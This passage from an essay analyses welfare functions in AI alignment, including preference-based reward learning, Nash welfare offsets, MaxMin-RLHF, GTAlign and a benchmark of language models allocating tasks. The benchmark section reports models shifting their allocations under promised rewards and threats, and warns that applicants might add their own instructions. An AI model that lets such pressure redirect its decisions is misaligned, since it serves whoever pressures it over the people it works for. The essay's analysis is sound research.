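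Response times are another possible signal of how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer. But some people read slowly, and some answers take longer to read. ResponseRank (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It trains the reward model to give the largest differences in score to the comparisons that the annotator decided fastest. In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry method to predict choices equally well.

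The response times in those simulations were artificial. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured the strength of a preference by how much annotators agreed. This works if people disagree mainly when the answers are about equally good, but not if they disagree because they want different things. In the example where a third of users prefer y by 10, an even split would look like a weak preference.

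Comparing response times within one person also can't show whether that person cares more than someone else. If Ana and Ben both decide fastest about factual errors and slowest about tone, the method treats them alike, even if Ana cares ten times as much about both. Standardizing each person's answers in a well-being survey has the same drawback.

### An estimator that follows the majority

Aouad and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns from ordinary comparisons. Standard training adjusts the gap between two answers' scores to match how often each answer wins. Their sign estimator counts only whether the user picked the higher-scoring answer, so training favors scores that agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible.

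They prove that, given enough data, this ranks answers by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In that case, for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. These differences cancel out, and the majority favors the answer with the higher average utility. Economists often assume this kind of symmetry when estimating demand for products, but it excludes the most troubling cases here. For example, if a third of users prefer y by 10 and the rest prefer z by 1.1, the average difference is 2.6 in favor of y. The first group is 7.4 above that average and the second is 3.7 below it.

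The sign estimator doesn't help in such cases, because with only two answers the standard method already follows the majority. It fails even in the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticize standard reward learning, where 70% of users have a weak preference. It helps when a reward model has to fit many comparisons at once and can't match every gap between scores.

They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated users and 43,834 pairs of answers from a training dataset published by Anthropic. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played each user, based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference vectors from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with true average utility from about 12% to 8%. The simulated utilities were not symmetric, so the method can work when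 its main assumption fails. But the "true" average came from GPT-4o-mini's stated probabilities, so a simulated user counted for more if the model gave more confident answers in that role.

### The assumptions that put users on one scale

All of these methods have to compare different users' preferences, and none learns how to do that from users' choices alone.

| Work | How it compares users | Evidence |
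|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and equally consistent choices show equally strong preferences | Proofs |
| Brodkey and colleagues | The same, and in the tests equal ratings mean equal utilities | Proofs, human coffee ratings and ratings by a language model |
| Ge and colleagues | Every preference vector has length 1 | Proofs |
| Aouad and colleagues | Equally consistent choices show equally strong preferences | Proofs and simulated users |
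| Kaufmann and colleagues | One utility function fits everyone, and signals of strength are compared only within groups | Experiments, with simulated response times |

The logistic formula resolves Jevons's doubt about comparing the sensitivity of different minds only if everyone's choices contain the same amount of random error. In that case, if we multiplied Ana's utilities by 1,000, she would choose more consistently, and we could observe that. But if Ana is careful and Ben is distracted, Ana will look like someone with stronger preferences. A designer who uses consistency to measure the strength of preferences therefore gives more weight to people who pay attention.

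Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 is a weaker assumption than zero-to-one normalization, because it doesn't require anyone to use the whole range. A user could give every answer a utility between 0.4 and 0.5, for example. However, distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies. In the example with average utilities of 0.092 and 0.036, moving zero down by 0.5 would add 0.5 to both averages and reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1, although users would lose as much utility as before.

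The choice of zero causes a similar problem when preference vectors have length 1. Adding the same constant to a feature of every answer leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so users make the same choices. But it shifts all of a user's utilities by an amount that depends on how much that user cares about the feature. The ranking by average utility stays the same, while Nash welfare and the standard deviation can change. Two comparisons per user therefore identify the distribution of preferences but not the zero needed for an inequality-averse rule.

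We could drop the requirement of equal length, estimate each user's vector separately and add the vectors up. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does this with explicit weights for different people, which at least makes the comparison between them visible. But when length counts, users can gain influence by exaggerating it. If the system measures strength by consistency, they could exaggerate by choosing consistently even when they barely prefer one output to another. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that users can't gain by lying if the system takes a majority vote on each comparison it will face. This prevents exaggeration because the vote ignores how much anyone cares.

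## Training an AI system towards a chosen welfare function and checking the result

A developer who trains a model on ordinary comparisons accepts whatever weighting of users the training method happens to produce. The alternative is to choose a welfare function first and train the system to score well on it. In this section, a utility is a score for how well a system's behavior suits a person or group. The procedure has six steps:

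1. Decide who counts, and whether each person or each group counts equally.
2. Estimate everyone's utility under each way the system could behave.
3. Fix the zero and the unit, so that the rule has the comparisons it needs.
4. Choose the rule and, if it has one, γ, and give a reason for the choice.
5. Train the system to raise the welfare score, or train several versions and keep the one that scores highest.
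6. Report the distribution of utilities as well as the total.

Whether groups or users count equally can change which system is chosen. Suppose A, B and C are three versions of a chatbot, and Ana, Ben and Chloe stand for groups with 10%, 60% and 30% of its users. If each group counts equally, B has the highest Nash welfare. If each user counts equally, A does, with a geometric mean of 7.7, compared with 6.5 for B and 5.3 for C. Counting groups equally gives each user in Ana's group six times the weight of a user in Ben's, which needs a justification beyond the fact that Ana's group is small.

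### Early systems

Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind published an early example in 2022, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to rank the drafts. Participants preferred the system's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the result.

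*MaxMin-RLHF*, published by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, applied the worst-off rule to training a language model. The method sorts people into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward. The researchers reported that minority groups' win rates rose by over 33% without a loss to the majority.

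The method has to compare levels of reward between groups, but the zero point of each group's reward model is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score in one group's model could therefore change which group looks worst served. Better results for minorities show that the method can be useful in practice, but not that it finds the group that is worst off.

### Training for a hundred different users

Even with an accurate reward model for every user, training may work for some users and fail for others. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this with simulated robots and scripted users, each of whom preferred a certain speed and, in some tests, a certain energy use or height. A user's satisfaction was

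e^(−d²/b),

averaged over time, where d is the gap between the robot's behavior and the user's target and b sets how fast satisfaction falls. For one user who wanted a high speed, standard training never got satisfaction above 0.001, even with more than twice the usual number of steps.

Kim and Choi's method uses some users as stepping stones to others. It trains the robot for one user, saves the result, and looks for another user whose wishes are within reach of one of the saved versions. At the end, each user gets the saved version that their own reward model scores highest. The table shows results for a simulated runner whose users cared only about speed and gave feedback without errors:

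| Method | Users | Average | Geometric mean (Nash) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each user | 12 | 0.341 | 0.183 | 0.018 |
| Inverse preference learning | 12 | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| Kim and Choi's method | 12 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
| Separate training for each user | 100 | 0.352 | 0.196 | 0.001 |
| Inverse preference learning | 100 | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| Kim and Choi's method | 100 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.235 |

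Across 16 combinations of robot, type of preference, number of users and quality of feedback, the new method had the highest Nash welfare every time and the best result for the worst-off user 15 times. Of the two older methods, separate training is better on average, but inverse preference learning, which learns from recorded behavior without a separate reward model, is better on Nash welfare and for the worst-off user. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

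Kim and Choi calculated Nash welfare and the minimum after training, rather than training on them. Each user got a personal version of the robot's behavior, so one user's gain took only training time away from the others. A company that has to choose one behavior for everybody faces a harder problem, which this experiment doesn't test.

Broome's doubt about whether prioritarianism is a rival to utilitarianism applies to the Nash column too. The logarithm of e^(−d²/b) is −d²/b, so if each robot's behavior is steady, Nash welfare ranks the methods in the same order as utilitarianism does with −d²/b as the utility. Real users' satisfaction might fall in a different pattern, in which case neither description would fit.

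When Kim and Choi always trained next for the worst-off of 100 users, average satisfaction fell from 0.365 to 0.208. Their method normally skips users whom no saved version yet serves reasonably well, because training for them directly tends to fail. They don't report the lowest satisfaction in this test, but the fall in the average suggests that even someone who judges results by the worst-off user may do better with a different rule for deciding what to train next.

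### When an assistant should ask a question

An assistant that receives a vague request can guess what the user wants or ask. Guessing saves time, but it favors people with common tastes. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the isoelastic family to work out how many questions to ask.

In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and B of its guesses are wrong. The user's utility is

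n − k − B,

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. Users come in two types with opposite tastes, but each preference has some chance of departing from its type. If nine in ten users belong to one type and n is only 3 or 6, a utilitarian assistant should ask nothing, however well the types predict tastes. It then guesses that everyone belongs to the majority.

A planner who is averse to inequality has more reason to have the assistant ask questions, but only up to a point. Asking about everything leaves every user with a utility of zero, which is perfectly equal but the lowest the model allows. As γ rises, the best number of questions can therefore rise and then fall. At very high γ, the assistant should ask nothing and instead make guesses that partly suit each type of user, so that it gets everything wrong for as few users as possible.

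Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and tried to identify all ten preferences. This time, each question reduced a user's utility by only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and 10 at γ = 10. Asking all ten questions gives every user a utility of 10 − 3 = 7, which is the best choice even under the worst-off rule. Whether strong inequality aversion means asking more or fewer questions therefore depends on how much users dislike answering them, which a developer can measure.

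Values of γ are harder to interpret because utility depends on how many preferences we include. If we add ten foods that nobody likes, the assistant guesses all ten preferences correctly for every user, and every utility rises by 10. This has the same effect as lowering the zero point of the utility scale, so the same γ gives less extra weight to users with unusual tastes, although their situation hasn't changed.

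### Counting the model's score as welfare

GTAlign, a training method described by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, uses Nash welfare with only two parties, the user and the language model. Its training reward is

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Half of U is the quality of the answer, 0.2 is for a suitable length and 0.3 is for not making the user wait through long reasoning. L gives 0.4 to quality, 0.2 to length and 0.4 to whether the model reasons in a prescribed format about costs and benefits. L is therefore a list of things the developer wants, and has nothing to do with whether a model can be well or badly off.

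Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, with four different rewards. These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Training reward | User welfare U | Model welfare L | √(U × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User welfare only | 0.584 | 0.531 | 0.538 |
| Model welfare only | 0.414 | 0.782 | 0.552 |
| Equal-weighted sum | 0.482 | 0.752 | 0.591 |
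| GTAlign | 0.540 | 0.751 | 0.634 |

GTAlign scores highest on social welfare as the researchers define it. But training on user welfare alone was better for users on three of the four tasks, and anyone who thinks that only people's welfare counts should prefer it. In a small study with human raters, GTAlign scored 4.15 out of 5 and an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 3.73. The raters didn't see answers from the model trained on user welfare alone, so the study doesn't test the more important comparison, between that model and GTAlign.

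The results are also weak evidence for multiplying U and L rather than adding them. On every task, the model trained on the product ended with a higher sum of U and L than the model trained on the sum, which could not have happened if training had worked equally well in both cases. Some of GTAlign's advantage must therefore come from the product being easier to train on, which is a good practical reason to use it but not an ethical one.

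The method is also inconsistent. Before answering, the model estimates payoffs for itself and the user under several possible actions. In the training prompt, Zhu and colleagues told it to choose the action with the largest sum of payoffs, but the reward uses their product. They also allowed negative payoffs, which a product can rank wrongly because −3 for both parties gives 9, while 2 for both gives only 4.

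### What to do when someone has zero

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, so it is zero if any one person's utility is zero. When a system has millions of users, somebody will nearly always get nothing from it, and different versions of the system will then tie at zero. Researchers usually fix this by adding a constant to each utility before multiplying.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of artificial agents in games where an agent that cooperates gives up some of its own reward. In one game, five agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Another group collected about 12% less and shared the work almost equally. Nash welfare was 70 for the first group and 270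 for the second, reflecting a difference that the total number of apples doesn't show.

The score was not a plain geometric mean, however. Mohamed and colleagues calculated

e^(average of log(1 + max(R + c, 0))) − 1,

where R is an agent's return. Without the added 1, the first group's score would have been at or near zero instead of 70. The further offset c was 5 in a game called Escape Room and 0 in the others. An Escape Room episode lasts at most five steps and an agent can lose 1 point per step, so 5 is just enough to keep every return from falling below zero. That makes the formula work, but it doesn't tell us how bad it is to lose a point.

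In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10. Suppose one group always gives the same agents the bad job, while another takes turns but coordinates so poorly that each agent averages only 0.85, a quarter of the best possible total. (Mohamed and colleagues found that a method for spreading the cost reduced output to about that level.)

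| Offset c | Fixed roles (−1, −1, −1, 10, 10) | Taking turns (0.85 each) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.85 | Fixed roles |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.85 | Taking turns |
| 5 | 6.96 | 5.85 | Fixed roles |

The ranking changes twice. With an offset of 5, the gap between −1 and 10 is proportionally small, so the formula puts less weight on the losers. With an offset of 0, the formula replaces their losses with zero. This is especially bad in another game, where the offset is 0 and an agent loses 50 points when another agent's beam hits it. An agent's return could fall from −1 to −1,000 without changing the score, which violates the strong Pareto principle.

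The same difficulty affects the question-asking model, where some users can end up with a utility of zero. In one proof, Park and colleagues add 1 to every utility "without loss of generality". This step is valid for the worst-off rule, which the proof is about, but not for other rules. Suppose a user has three unknown preferences, the two types are equally common, and each preference has a 10% chance of differing from its type. Asking one question gives an average utility of 1.64 and leaves 9% of users with zero. Asking none and hedging gives an average of 1.5 and leaves 4.5% with zero. At γ = 1, the assistant should ask one question if 1 is added to every utility, but none if 0.01 is added.

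Search engines offer a third case. Barman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search*, choose search results by Nash welfare, with attributes such as colors in place of people. A color's utility is the total similarity between the query and the results in that color, plus a "smoothing constant" η. Suppose the engine has selected a red shirt with a similarity of 1, and the second place could go to an equally similar red shirt or to a blue one with similarity s. The blue shirt wins if

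(1 + η)(s + η) > (2 + η)η, which simplifies to s > η/(1 + η).

The blue shirt must have a similarity above 0.5 if η is 1, but only above about 0.01 if η is 0.01. The choice of η therefore determines how irrelevant a result can be and still be included for variety.

A developer can choose the offset η by deciding how much more a small gain should count for a person at zero than for a person at u. The ratio is (u + η)/η, so if the second person is at 9, it is 10 when η is 1 and 901 when η is 0.01. It also helps to define zero, for example as the level at which the user would be just as well off without the assistant. If some users are below that level, a Kolm–Pollak rule avoids the need for an offset.

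### When the worst-off group is only the worst measured

Maximin avoids the offset problem, but it depends entirely on the lowest estimate. Suppose a developer measures the utility of one large group exactly, at 0.5. Another 20 small groups each have a true utility of 0.6, estimated with a standard error of 0.1. Each small group has a 16% chance of an estimate below 0.5, so the chance that at least one falls below is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. The developer will almost certainly train the system for a group that isn't the worst off, and will probably train it for a different group after taking a new sample next month.

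An average over the 21 groups has a standard error of only about 0.02, because the errors largely cancel out. Rules with a moderate γ lie between the average and a rule that considers only the worst-off group. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can collect more data from small groups before training, or pull uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Adjusting the estimates is cheaper but can hide a small group that is badly served, so collecting more data is better when a mistake would do serious harm.

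### Choosing gamma because it works

Barman and colleagues replace Nash welfare with a wider family of welfare functions, whose parameter p equals 1 − γ, and suggest that developers adjust p to the task. This is reasonable for colors, because nobody is worse off if a search for shirts shows few green ones. But they also propose the method for advertisements, where the attributes are sellers and each seller's utility is exposure to customers. Developers who choose γ to give the most pleasing page of results then also determine how business is divided between firms, perhaps without ever considering that question.

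Zhu and colleagues justify using the product on the principle that social welfare should be zero whenever one party's welfare is zero, so that training can't neglect either side. But they show that every rule in the family with γ of 1 or more has this property. The principle therefore excludes adding U and L but doesn't favor γ = 1 over γ = 2. A model's failure to follow a prescribed format also probably shouldn't count as heavily as a user getting nothing.

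Developers can justify a learning rate by the performance it produces, but they can't justify γ that way, because they need γ to define good performance. If a developer tries five values of γ and keeps the one with the highest average user rating, the real objective is the average rating, and γ is a means to it. That may be a sensible objective, but the developer should then call the method utilitarian.

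### AI systems that allocate resources themselves

A model can also divide resources between others without anyone having specified a welfare function. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 language models do this. In each of 63 simulations, a model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. If a recipient failed, the allocating model could pass the question to another. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like getting paid work.

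Shi and colleagues measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received, so 1 means equal shares. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to the amount of text used to produce them. For each simulation, they multiplied fairness by efficiency, then averaged the results to get the overall score.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
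|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Always one of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

The numbers only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, accepting a lot of inequality for the sake of efficiency. A rule that favored the most efficient recipients reached 122, while no model got above 70. GPT-5-High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3-0324, so it wasn't trading fairness for efficiency. Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and each of the two simple rules at the bottom of the table outscored all 20.

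Much of this looks like poor allocation rather than a moral view. Shi and colleagues found that several models with high general ability relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance. The allocators' input also included only the three most recent rounds, while the simple rules used running totals, so some models may have lacked the information to identify who had received the least.

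"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word for what the test measures. If a recipient's utility is the number of tasks it gets, the total is largely fixed, so a utilitarian would hardly care who gets them. Correct answers benefit the people who asked the questions, who aren't among the 12 recipients. For the same reason, the overall score isn't a social welfare function. The average number of tasks multiplied by (1 − Gini) would be a rank-weighted social welfare function, but efficiency measures something other than the average number of tasks.

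The finding that allocations are easy to change is more convincing. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models. Promising rewards for equal allocations and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised average fairness by 0.08, and lowered average efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 respectively. Appeals to evidence and social norms raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value in itself by only 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most under threats, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 17.9 in efficiency. An organization that lets a model allocate anything valuable should therefore test the model with the exact instructions it will receive, and prevent applicants from adding their own.

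All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. An auditor could learn more by telling the model how well off each person would be under each option. If it chooses B from our options A, B and C, its choice fits an isoelastic rule with γ between about 0.39 and 3.6, and further choices would narrow the range. The auditor could then check whether the implied γ stays the same after swapping the people's names, rewording the instructions and shortening the reasoning. If it changes each time, the model isn't following any one welfare function.

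### A checklist

Retraining a system for every possible objection would be expensive. It is much cheaper to save several trained versions, estimate everyone's utility under each, and recalculate which version ranks first after each of these changes:

1. **Rescale one person.** Multiply one person's or group's utilities by 10. If the choice changes, the rule needs a common unit, and the developer should say where that unit comes from. Nash welfare should pass, but adding an offset can make it fail.
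2. **Shift the zero.** Add the same constant to everyone's utilities, then to one group's alone. If the first change matters, explain what zero stands for. If only the second matters, explain how we know that zero means the same thing for each group. Try several offsets too, if the formula has one.
3. **Add a bad option.** Include a behavior that nobody would want and repeat any normalization. This matters for Kim and Choi's training method, which compares users by how a behavior ranks in a fixed pool of examples. Adding terrible examples to the pool can make some users look better served than before.
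4. **Vary γ.** Find the switching values and report them as the weight on a small gain to a badly served user compared with a well-served one.
5. **Drop a group.** Leave out each group in turn. With Nash welfare and equal weights, leaving out Ana's group moves the choice from B to A, and leaving out Chloe's moves it to C, while leaving out Ben's changes nothing. If a small group decides the result, check how accurately we have measured its utilities. If leaving out a large group never changes anything, check whether the system has learned anything from its members.
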